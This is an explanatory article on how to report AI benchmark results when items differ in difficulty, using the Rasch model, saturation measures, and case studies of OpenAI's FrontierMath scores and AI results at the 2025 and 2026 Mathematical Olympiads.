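# How to report partial progress on AI benchmarks whose items differ widely in difficulty

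## What a benchmark percentage measures when items differ in difficulty

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to test and compare AI models. Each separately scored question or task is an item. Model developers and outside evaluators usually summarize the results as a headline score, the percentage of items the model solved.

Items vary between benchmarks. In MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, an item is one of 12,257 multiple-choice questions. In SWE-bench Verified, it is one of 500 real problem reports from software projects, which the model must resolve by changing the code. In WebArena, it is one of 812 multi-step tasks on websites. In the *Data* chapter of their Stanford University textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) represent the results of every evaluation, whatever its items, as a table with a row for each model and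 a column for each item. Each cell holds a 1 for success, a 0 for failure or sometimes a partial mark. A model's headline score is the average of its row.

Averaging a model's results discards the information about which items it solved. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that accuracy treats all questions alike. An item that nearly every model gets right therefore adds as much to the score as one that only the best model gets right. Averaging loses little information when the items are all about equally hard, but some benchmarks, such as the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, range from student exercises to research problems. A score of 25% on such a benchmark could belong to a model that solved most of the exercises and nothing else, or to one that solved a few items of every kind.

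Readers also tend to treat the percentage as more than a count. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in *New Report* (2026), separates two questions that a single accuracy figure might answer: how well the model does on this set of items, and how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Truong and Koyejo's chapter *Validity* describes a further inference, from "answered 430 of 500 questions" to "has strong reasoning ability". More items and tighter error bars help in generalising to similar questions, but not in inferring reasoning ability. Both inferences depend on what the solved items demanded, and therefore on what it means for an item to be hard.

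### Three ways to define difficulty

The oldest way to judge an item's difficulty is to ask someone who knows the subject. The question writers for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 advanced science questions, labelled their items from hard undergraduate to expert level. Other benchmarks use school grades or annotators' ratings of easy, medium or hard. A difficulty tier is a group of items that a benchmark's makers judge to be about equally hard. Expert labels are available before any model has attempted the items, but they are opinions, and NIST raises the possibility that the GPQA labels are inaccurate even as a guide to what people find hard.

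A second way to measure difficulty is to time people doing the tasks. METR, a research group in Berkeley, hired programmers to do the tasks in its test suite and recorded how long they took. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of rewriting part of a trading program to run faster on graphics chips, which took about eight hours. The easiest tasks in the suite take a few seconds. Everybody understands units of time, and unlike labels such as "expert", they let us say that one task takes ten times as long as another.

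The third way estimates difficulty from which models fail, without using data from people. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) collected the published results of thousands of models, including 4,359 for MMLU-Pro, and estimated each item's difficulty from the pattern of successes and failures. They then sorted the items by difficulty into ten equal groups and tested a family of models whose results they had not used in the estimates. Accuracy fell steadily from the easiest group to the hardest, so the estimates carried over to new models reasonably well. But this definition requires results from many models, and if none of them solves an item, we learn only that it is too hard for all of them.

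Different definitions of difficulty can rank the same items differently. When NIST estimated the difficulty of GPQA-Diamond questions from the results of 22 models, the estimates were only weakly related to the question writers' labels. Any claim that a model "solved the hard ones" therefore needs to specify which definition of difficulty it uses.

### The Rasch curve

To see what difficulty does to a percentage, it helps to have a rule that links the two. The simplest in common use is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960 for tests taken by people. It gives every test taker an ability and every item a difficulty, places both on the same scale, and makes the chance of success depend only on the gap between them:

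P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a test taker's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units and 95% at three, and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% at one, two and three units below. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The zero point is a convention, since adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty leaves these chances unchanged. "Ability" here means a position on this scale, as estimated from these items, not intelligence in general. Item response theory, the family of statistical models that includes the Rasch model, is used to estimate the positions from real results. In the example below, they are given.

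### One score, two models

Take an invented benchmark of 400 items. A quarter of them are easy (difficulty 0), half are medium (difficulty 2) and a quarter are hard (difficulty 4). Model A has an ability of 0.5 and follows the Rasch curve. It is half a unit above the easy items, which gives a 62% chance on each. It is 1.5 units below the medium items (18%) and 3.5 units below the hard ones (3%). Weighting each chance by the tier's share of the benchmark gives the headline score:

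0.25 × 0.622 + 0.50 × 0.182 + 0.25 × 0.029 ≈ 0.254

Model B also scores 25%, but it solves a quarter of the items in every tier.

| Tier | Items | Solved by model A (expected) | Solved by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0) | 100 | about 62 | 25 |
| Medium (difficulty 2) | 200 | about 36 | 50 |
| Hard (difficulty 4) | 100 | about 3 | 25 |
| Headline score | 400 | 25% | 25% |

A user with easy tasks to delegate would much prefer model A. Someone worried about the hardest tasks a model might be able to do should pay more attention to model B, which solved about eight times as many hard items.

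No single ability on the Rasch scale fits Model B's results. A 25% success rate implies an ability of about −1.1 on the easy items, 0.9 on the medium items and 2.9 on the hard items. The model might score this way because it is strong in one subject and weak in the rest, or because some of the answers were in its training data. If the difficulty ratings came from human judgment, they may not match how hard the items are for this model. The simplest explanation is guessing, since random answers on a multiple-choice test with four options would score about 25% in every tier.

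For model A, the headline score loses no information about ability. Truong and Koyejo's chapter *Models* explains that a row of results can be reduced to its total without this loss when, once the total is known, knowing which items the model solved adds no information about its ability. Among statistical models in which success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty, only the Rasch model meets this condition. Suppose a test taker attempts one easy item and one hard item from the benchmark above and solves exactly one of them. Under the Rasch model, the odds that it was the easy one are exp(4), or about 55 to 1, whatever the test taker's ability. Learning which item it was therefore doesn't help estimate that ability.

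For model B, the same odds are even. The pattern can show whether the curve fits at all. Truong and Koyejo conclude that anyone who wants to rely on average scores should first test whether the Rasch model fits the data. That test needs results for each item, which a headline score does not include.

### Floor effects, ceiling effects and saturation

The ability needed to gain one percentage point varies with the starting score, even for a model that follows the curve exactly. On the invented benchmark, a model needs 1.5 more units of ability to go from 25% to 50%, but 2.5 more to go from 4% to 25%, which is a smaller gain in points.

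The distortion is worst at the two ends. A model of ability 2 scores 50% and a model of ability 3 scores 67%, a difference of 17 points. Between abilities 7 and 8, the score rises by only about 1 point, from 98.5% to 99.4%. This is a ceiling effect, where the items are too easy to show the difference between the models. There is also a floor effect between abilities −4 and −3, where the score rises only from 0.6% to 1.5% because nearly everything is too hard for both models. With 400 items, chance typically shifts the gap between two models' scores by about 3 points in the middle of the range and by about 0.7 points near the top. The 17-point gain is much larger than the shift expected from chance, but the 1-point gain near the top is not.

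The realistic minimum and maximum scores on a benchmark are seldom 0% and 100%. MMLU, the older test that MMLU-Pro builds on, offers four answers to each question, so blind guessing earns 25%. Lee reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4% and GPT-3, the best model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, those scores correspond to knowing about 10% and 25% of the answers. Around 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the realistic maximum is near 93%. Leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee considers that range narrow enough for the differences to be noise.

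A benchmark's makers can move its floor and ceiling further apart by varying the difficulty of the questions, but this makes the benchmark less precise at each level. The LessWrong essay *a benchmark is a sensor* uses the example of a budget of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the benchmark separates models finely around that level but not elsewhere. If the questions span a wide range of difficulty, the benchmark can separate models at every level in that range, but the result is noisier because only a few questions bear on any one level. Partial scores are common on mixed benchmarks because their questions cover such a wide range.

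Many well-known benchmarks have too few hard items. *Lost in Benchmarks* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 11 of them using results from 12 models. Even the more demanding benchmarks tested models with abilities above 3.0 on items with difficulties as low as 1.0. On a plain Rasch curve, a model whose ability is two units above an item's difficulty has an 88% chance of answering it correctly. Those models are now old, and later ones have widened the gap.

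A benchmark is saturated when leading models solve nearly all of it and it no longer separates them. The *Best Practice* document (2026) of NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, tells outside evaluators to check for saturation before they choose a test, and warns that benchmarks that are too hard are no better for comparing models. Developers seem to make the same check. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models were released without scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, though it allows that a company may also leave out a test because of cost or positioning.

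Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to measure how common saturation is. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the gap's standard error. It approaches 1 as the top models become impossible to tell apart. By this index, 29 of 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

The count depends heavily on how the error is computed. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues compute the error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of items. For a 400-item benchmark with leaders at 96% and 93%, this gives an index of 0.84, which they class as high. Using all 400 items gives 0.03, which they class as low. When they switched to the full number of items, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks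 barely changed. The index can also be high when the top models have similar low scores. If they cluster at 20%, for example, Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and a high index does not mean the benchmark is solved.

### Six answers to what should be reported

A score of 25% usually lies well clear of the ceiling, and in that middle range the mix of solved items can differ most from one model to the next. People who publish and use benchmark results give six different answers to the question of what to report there:

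1. Report one percentage, the share of all items that the model solved.
2. Report a separate percentage for each difficulty tier.
3. Report the model's ability, which item response theory estimates on the same scale as the difficulty of the items.
4. Report the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually half the time.
5. Report the hardest items that the model solved, together with how many such items it tried.
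6. Run the model on each item several times, and report how many items it solved at least once and how many it solved every time.

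## Two announcements compared with the problems solved: FrontierMath and the Mathematical Olympiad

When companies announce a new model, they usually give the first of these answers, a single score. They announced two famous mathematics results this way in 2024 and 2025. In both cases, later information shows at least roughly which problems the model solved.

### FrontierMath and its tiers

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, introduced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it. Epoch keeps nearly all of the problems secret so that models cannot learn the answers in training. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A computer grades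 the answer and gives one point if it is correct, however the model arrived at it.

At the time, about 25% of the problems were at the level of mathematical olympiads (Tier 1), 50% were at graduate level (Tier 2) and 25% were at research level (Tier 3). Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* relays an account from Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, of how Epoch rated the problems. Epoch based the tiers on expert judgments of how much background knowledge each problem needs, how many hours an expert would take to find the key ideas, and how many more hours the calculation would take.

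The benchmark's reputation came mostly from its hardest problems. Epoch showed some of the research-level problems to Fields Medal winners, including Timothy Gowers, who thought these problems were on a different level from olympiad ones. His comment was fair for the problems he saw, but a quarter of the benchmark was at olympiad level.

### OpenAI's 25% for o3

On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, its newest reasoning model, had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath. Fortune (2025) reported that models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had solved less than 2%. OpenAI gave no breakdown by tier. The next day Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI cautioned that o3 might do poorly on the hardest tier.

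A quarter of the problems are in Tier 1, so a model could score 25% by solving all of the olympiad-level problems and nothing else. Glazer said that of the problems Epoch had seen models solve so far, about 40% were in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 10% in Tier 3. Those figures do not describe OpenAI's o3 run, but if o3's successes had the same mix, it solved 40% of Tier 1, 25% of Tier 2 and 10% of Tier 3. The table compares that estimate with two other patterns that also give a score of 25%.

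| Tier | Share of problems | Solves only Tier 1 | Glazer's mix | Same rate in every tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (olympiad) | 25% | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| 2 (graduate) | 50% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 3 (research) | 25% | 0% | 10% | 25% |

Even the 10% may overstate the model's mathematical ability. Glazer added that most of the Tier 3 solutions, and many in Tier 2, came from "heuristic shortcuts rather than genuine mathematical understanding". A model that works out a few small cases and guesses the pattern gets the same credit as one that could prove the result.

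A second issue emerged in January 2025, when Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned and owned the 300 problems at the core of the benchmark, and had access to the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50. Epoch was still finalising that holdout set. It had needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, which many of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. There is no evidence that it did, but a developer can also benefit from a test by using it to choose between methods. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* later reported that OpenAI held the solutions to 247 of the 300 problems.

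### Two results for o3-mini

OpenAI published a partial breakdown on 31 January 2025, when it released a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported that o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including over 28% of Tier 3 problems. The company called these numbers provisional. Without the tool, the model needed eight attempts per problem to reach 20%.

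If Tier 3 made up a quarter of the problems, these figures imply a success rate of about 33% on Tiers 1 and 2 together. On the Rasch curve, the drop from 33% to 28% on Tier 3 is only a quarter of a unit of difficulty. So o3-mini's results closely resembled those of the invented model B, which solved the same share of every tier. Either o3-mini was nearly as good at research problems as at easier ones, or the tiers did not reflect how hard the problems were for it.

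Epoch's own test of o3-mini, also at high effort, gave 11%. When Epoch ran the model at medium effort, its success rate was much higher in Tier 1 than in Tiers 2 and 3. The two organisations' headline scores differed by a factor of three, and their results also disagreed on whether the model did worse on the hard tier.

In early 2025, a former olympiad silver medallist from Hungary argued that people, including the medallist, had read far too much into these scores. Glazer had also been shocked by o3's 25% and had expected the model to win an olympiad gold medal easily. But as far as the medallist knew, o3-mini, the closest publicly available model to o3, could not solve a single recent olympiad problem. On a Hungarian school competition that asks for proofs, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader would.

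The medallist put most of this down to the kind of problem FrontierMath uses, which must have an answer that a computer can check. People who set competitions find it surprisingly hard to write creative problems of this kind, and many of their attempts come down to recognising a familiar idea and calculating without mistakes. Perhaps each tier contained a similar share of such problems, which would explain why o3-mini did about equally well on every tier. A score of 32% would then show how many such problems the benchmark contained, and would not place the model at the level of either a good schoolchild or a researcher. A later score of 60% would be just as hard to interpret. The next model might have become slightly better at proofs, or it might have solved all the simple problems and started on the deep ones, and a reader who cannot see the problems cannot tell which.

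Glazer replied that OpenAI's high scores came from drastically longer reasoning than ordinary users could get. The records he had of the high-scoring o3-mini run were extremely long, and they showed the model doing a fairly good job of catching its own errors and backtracking until it found an approach it was confident in. This counts against one part of the medallist's argument, the assumption that more time would not help much. But Glazer also said that Epoch did not know what produced the higher scores, which might reflect extreme amounts of computation, extra tools, or a majority vote over many attempts. He was fairly sure that the public had no way to get that performance from the model, let alone performance that would "crush" the olympiad.

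The medallist found the point about error-catching interesting but stood by the rest. They would have preferred OpenAI to report results on the olympiad rather than on a benchmark that outsiders could not see.

### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and Epoch soon reported that it scored around 10% on FrontierMath. Crouse (2025) adds in *OpenAI's o3* that OpenAI's newer and smaller o4-mini scored between 15% and 19%, and that o3-mini also scored higher than o3.

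OpenAI's December chart partly explains the drop. It showed o3's result as a bar in two shades, and the lower of the two figures matched Epoch's, according to a TechCrunch story reposted by BusinessGhana. Second Thoughts understood the higher figure, the 25% that most people remember, to be the best of 1,000 attempts, though Glazer's reply suggests that even Epoch was not sure.

The model had changed as well. Candid.Technology reports that Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had made the released version cheaper to run and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* describes a similar drop on a different test, a set of visual puzzles, where the ARC Prize Foundation found the released o3 much weaker than the December preview.

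The problems may also have differed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's runs, and that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. OpenAI's 25% would be 45 of 180 problems, and Epoch's 10% is 29 of 290. Suppose that all 180 older problems were kept in the new collection of 300, that all 29 problems o3 solved were among them, and that o3 would also have solved the ten public problems Epoch left out. Its score on the older set would still be only 39 of 180, or 22%, and it is very unlikely that every solved problem came from that set. Most of the gap probably came from differences in the model version and the amount of computation. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much came from each, because the company did not release the December version.

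### The 2025 olympiad, problem by problem

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported a result on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. The IMO has six problems, each worth seven points, and contestants must write full proofs. The problems become public after the contest, so anyone can read the ones behind a score.

Both companies' experimental systems earned 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Willison notes that both got full marks on problems 1 to 5 and failed problem 6. A year earlier, Google had needed two to three days of computation to solve four of the six problems. AFP (2025) reports that Google's new system finished within the contestants' limit of four and a half hours. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released competitions, found that publicly available models scored below 40%.

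Before the contest, Epoch AI warned that some possible results would generate hype without telling us anything new. Afterwards, its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the gold medals were largely such a result. Its argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, who rates problems in steps of five. Chen's *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* (2025) describes 25 as medium, the lowest rating at which members of the top teams might conceivably struggle. Epoch AI describes a problem rated 40 as hard and one rated 50 as "brutal".

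| Problem | Subject | Rating | What it asks of people, in Epoch's view | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | A single insight | Solved, with a lot of algebra |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | A long grind | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | The obvious approach works | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Straightforward work through many cases | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | The obvious approach works | Solved |
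| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Creativity, abstraction and a long solution | No correct answer |

This olympiad had no problems rated between 25 and 50. Such a stretch of the difficulty scale without any items is called a coverage gap, and this one fell where a result would have been most useful. A system that could only just solve problems rated 25 and one that could solve problems rated 45 would both have scored 35 points. An olympiad normally has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Since 2000, only one other year had five problems rated 25 or lower, and only two other problems were rated 50.

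Earlier systems had solved problems at least as hard as the five. In May 2025 Google announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. AlphaProof, the specialised system behind Google's 2024 result, had solved one rated 40. Even the publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 of the 2025 olympiad when MathArena gave it four attempts, and it came close on problems 4 and 5. In each attempt the model wrote 32 solutions and chose one through a knockout tournament. Solving problems rated up to 25 was therefore unsurprising, and failing to solve the one rated 50 ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

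Epoch calls the ratings subjective, and vEnhance (2024), who created them, explains in *MOHS was a mistake* that he regretted publishing them after seeing how students argued about difficulty. They also rate difficulty for people. No public model that MathArena tried solved problem 1, although it was by far the easiest on this scale. But the contestants' results confirm that problem 6 was exceptionally hard. According to Willison, only 6 of about 630 contestants solved it completely, and 55 others got any points for it. These results support the top end of the scale without relying on one coach's opinion, though they don't show how hard the other five problems were for a machine.

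Epoch did find new evidence in the results that the systems could be reliable in work that is hard to verify. Each system could submit only one solution per problem, and all five of its proofs were complete, with no logical gaps. No computer can automatically check a proof written in ordinary language. FrontierMath could not have provided this evidence, because its grader checks only the final answer. The gold medals were therefore better evidence of how reliably the systems could write proofs than of how hard a problem they could solve.

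### What the 2026 olympiad added

Models have since far exceeded both results. Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on FrontierMath's first three tiers in Epoch AI's own test. That score predates a June 2026 correction that dealt with errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. In July 2026, AI systems achieved full marks at the olympiad.

*AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* (GMA News) reports that the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) were the first to announce perfect scores. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched them. RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was the lightest in a family of three, according to Richard Chen's *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (2026).

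The 2026 contest had several problems on which a strong system might have failed. Cline, a company that makes AI coding tools, gives the median human score as 7 points on problems 1 and 4, 2 on problem 5, 1 on problem 2, and 0 on problems 3 and 6. The US team, which finished second, also lost the most points on problems 2, 3 and 6, according to IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2026). Full marks therefore required solving several problems that very good students found hard, whereas the 2025 gold medals had required none from the hard end of the scale. But because of the ceiling effect, a perfect score does not show how much harder the problems could have been before the system lost points.

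A gold medal can mean three complete solutions or six, so scores below the maximum are more informative when reported with the points for each problem. In Cline's test, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 35, the same total as the 2025 gold medallists from Google and OpenAI. Those systems solved five problems completely and got no points on the sixth, while Kimi K3 solved four completely and got partial credit on the other two. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30, one point above the cutoff for gold, with only three complete solutions.

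The test set-up mattered here too. The investor Deedy Das gave the 2026 problems to four models, and GMA News reports that all of them scored 42. One of the four, Kimi K3, scored seven points lower when Cline tested it on the same problems.

### False, incomplete and impossible to check

No later evidence shows that OpenAI's 25% was false, but the description that went with such scores was wrong. When OpenAI announced o3-mini, it presented the model's FrontierMath results as "research-level mathematics", although only about a quarter of the problems belonged to the research tier. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now uses that term only for Tier 4, which Epoch added later, and describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. The inference that a model scoring 25% on FrontierMath would easily win olympiad gold also failed for the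 models that people could use in early 2025.

The 25% reported for o3 on FrontierMath was true but incomplete, since it was the higher of two figures and wasn't broken down by tier. The 2025 olympiad gold medal results were incomplete in a similar way, because "five of six" leaves out how easy the five problems were. For the olympiad, outsiders could supply the missing information. Epoch had the problems, their difficulty ratings and the systems' proofs, and published its analysis within weeks. For FrontierMath, only OpenAI could have said which problems o3 solved.

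Outsiders also could not check how much computation OpenAI used for o3, or whether its access to the solutions had made any difference. They could check more of the olympiad results, but not all of them. Only Google officially entered in 2025 and had its result certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI tested its own model and had three former medallists grade the proofs. The contest's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Under the tighter 2026 rules, companies received the problems only after the students had finished and had to submit within a set time. Xiaohongshu says the rules also prohibited human intervention during the test.

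## The case for a single percentage

A single percentage is the easiest result to check. Anyone with the answer key and the model's answers can recompute it by counting, without a statistical model or an opinion about which items are hard. It also leaves a developer less room to pick flattering results after the test. If everyone reports the share of all items solved, a developer has only one figure to announce. Otherwise, on a benchmark with three difficulty tiers and ten subjects, it could search 30 combinations and announce the best one.

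A developer can still choose which benchmarks to report and which version of the model to run. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. It is hard to tell how common this is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' estimated capabilities on nine benchmarks whose results leading developers publish and on ten others. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers optimise for the published benchmarks or report them selectively, though with so few benchmarks it could have missed a modest effect.

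Percentages are also directly comparable between models tested on the same items under the same conditions. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) checked its model rankings against those of HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models on a common set of benchmarks. On ten shared benchmarks, the average correlation was 0.74. On four others, which required the model's written answer to match a label exactly, it was only 0.25, probably because HELM's prompts included worked examples. Only three models were in both sets, so these correlations are rough.

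### Why the total can be enough

There is also a mathematical argument for the total. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, defend adding up the items against colleagues who regard it as outdated. They point to the Rasch model, under which the total is a sufficient statistic, meaning that it loses no information about ability.

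The proof takes a few lines. Let θ be the model's ability and bᵢ the difficulty of item i, and let xᵢ be 1 if the model solves the item and 0 if it fails. Assume that for a model of given ability, success on one item does not change its chances on another. We can then multiply the Rasch probabilities for all the items to get the probability of a whole pattern of results, x:

P(x | θ) = exp(θr − Σxᵢbᵢ) / Π(1 + exp(θ − bᵢ)), where r = Σxᵢ is the number solved

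To find how likely this pattern is among all patterns with the same total, divide by the probability of getting r items right in any combination. The factor exp(θr) and the product in the denominator are the same for all those patterns, so they cancel:

P(x | r) = exp(−Σxᵢbᵢ) / C(r)

Here C(r) is the sum of exp(−Σyᵢbᵢ) over every pattern y with r successes. Ability no longer appears in the formula, so once we know that a model solved 100 of 400 items, the chance that it solved these particular 100 depends only on the items' difficulties. We therefore learn nothing more about its ability from knowing which ones it solved.

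Under the Rasch model, an AI model that solved only the 100 hardest items would get the same ability estimate as one that solved only the 100 easiest. But the Rasch model makes the first pattern so improbable, at any ability, that a sensible reader would reject the Rasch model rather than accept the estimate.

The proof also requires every model to take the same items, since 100 successes on a harder set would imply a higher ability. The items must have equal discrimination too, meaning that the chance of success rises equally sharply with ability on every item. If item i has its own discrimination aᵢ, the Rasch gap θ − bᵢ becomes aᵢ(θ − bᵢ), and the sufficient statistic becomes the weighted total Σaᵢxᵢ. Items that separate strong models from weak ones more sharply then count for more, but an item's difficulty still doesn't affect its weight. The result also fails if models can guess correctly,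 because a correct answer to a hard question is weaker evidence of ability when it could be luck.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses sufficiency to find faulty questions. If the total is sufficient, models that answer one question correctly should tend to do better on the others, so a question that breaks this pattern is suspect. When experts inspected the flagged questions in nine benchmarks, up to 84% had evident flaws. Such flaws can change even a simple ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place after a revision dealt with the roughly 5% of questions that were invalid.

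### When the conditions fail

Unequal discrimination weakens the proof more than it distorts the ranking. Sijtsma and colleagues draw on a 1988 result by Grayson, which assumes only that items are independent, that they measure a single ability, and that the chance of success never falls as ability rises. Under these assumptions, test takers with higher totals have higher ability on average. In simulations with unequal discrimination, the total often tracked true ability better than a formal estimate did, because the formal method had to estimate every item's properties from limited data.

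In results from language models, how closely the ranking by estimated ability matches the ranking by accuracy depends on the statistical model. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of about 80 language models, and the two rankings matched almost exactly (a rank correlation of 0.9999), as the proof predicts. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), accuracy and estimated ability correlated at 0.96 to 0.99, but 23–31% of language models moved by more than ten places. The Rasch model cannot produce such moves when all the language models answer the same items, so preferring the new order means trusting a more complicated statistical model.

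A more basic objection, which *Rejoinder to McNeish and Mislevy* attributes to McNeish, is that people often use totals without evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. MMLU is a good test of this objection. In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analysed the answers of 1,000 openly available models to its 14,042 questions, about 78% of which are outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). Although ability on the STEM questions and ability on the rest correlated at 0.965, someone who picked the top 50 models for technical work by overall score would miss about 11 of the 50 that ranked highest on the STEM questions alone.

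### The benchmark's own mix of difficulties

The mix of difficulties can distort a comparison in the same way as the mix of subjects. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, place a benchmark's items on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). If s(z) is a model's chance of success at difficulty z, its score on n items is:

S = (1/n) Σs(zᵢ)

The headline score is therefore average performance over whatever mix of difficulties the benchmark's makers chose. The table below shows how models A and B, which both scored 25% on the invented 400-item benchmark, would score if only the mix changed.

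| Share of easy, medium and hard items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 50%, 25% (original) | 25% | 25% |
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 34% | 25% |
| 10%, 50%, 40% | 16% | 25% |

Sun and colleagues prove a limit on how far such a change can move the gap between two models:

|gap on the benchmark − gap under the target mix| ≤ L × W

The target mix is the one the reader cares about. W is the average distance that items would have to move along the scale to turn one mix into the other. L is the steepest rate at which the gap between the two models changes with difficulty. Going from the first row of the table to the last moves 15% of the items from one end of the scale to the other, so W is 0.15. If model B also solves a quarter of the items at every difficulty between the tiers, L is 1 for these two models, so the gap can move by at most 15 points. It actually moves by about 9. If the gap under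 the target mix is larger than L × W, the benchmark is guaranteed to rank the two models correctly.

A reader who has only headline scores can't apply this limit, because L depends on how each model's success varies with difficulty. The limit also makes reversals look more likely than they are for models that follow the Rasch curve. The more able of two such models has a better chance on every item, so the mix of items changes the size of its lead but not the order. Reversals require a model like B, whose results do not fit the curve. Sun and colleagues estimate difficulty with a Rasch-type model, so where the Rasch-type model fits well, a mismatched mix should mostly distort the size of the gaps between scores.

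### Improvements that fall between items

A benchmark can also miss progress altogether. Suppose a model improves only on problems of difficulty 0.60 to 0.75, and the benchmark has no items in that range. The model's chance of success on every item stays the same, so repeating the test would not reveal the improvement.

Sun and colleagues prove this as a theorem about coverage gaps. Let G be the width of the benchmark's largest gap and w the width of the range in which the model improved. If w is no larger than G, the improvement may fit entirely between two items, and no statistical test is guaranteed to detect it more often than it raises false alarms. If w is larger than G, at least one item must fall inside the range, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement.

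Even then, the headline score may not show the improvement. The test in the proof compares results item by item, and under the theorem the model can get worse outside the range, which could leave the average unchanged. But improvements confined to a narrow range may be rare. On the Rasch curve, a gain in ability raises the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of a gap.

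### Twenty-five benchmarks compared with an even spread

To see how common these problems are, Sun and colleagues examined 25 benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science, medicine and other fields. For 21 of them, they ran 12 models of 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, up to 32 times per item. For the four agentic benchmarks, in which models carry out multi-step tasks, they used published results from 15 to 66 models. They fitted a Rasch model to each benchmark, allowing for guessing on multiple-choice questions, and rescaled the difficulties so that the easiest item was at 0 and the hardest at 1.

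They then compared each benchmark with an even spread of items. In 10 of the 25, the items would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the scale to become evenly spread. Eight had a coverage gap of at least a tenth of the scale. The table shows five of the benchmarks. HumanEval consists of programming problems, and AIME is a US mathematics competition for school students.

| Benchmark | Items | Average distance from even spread | Largest gap | Five largest gaps combined |
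|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.079 | 0.158 | 0.492 |
| AIME 2026 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.119 | 0.507 |

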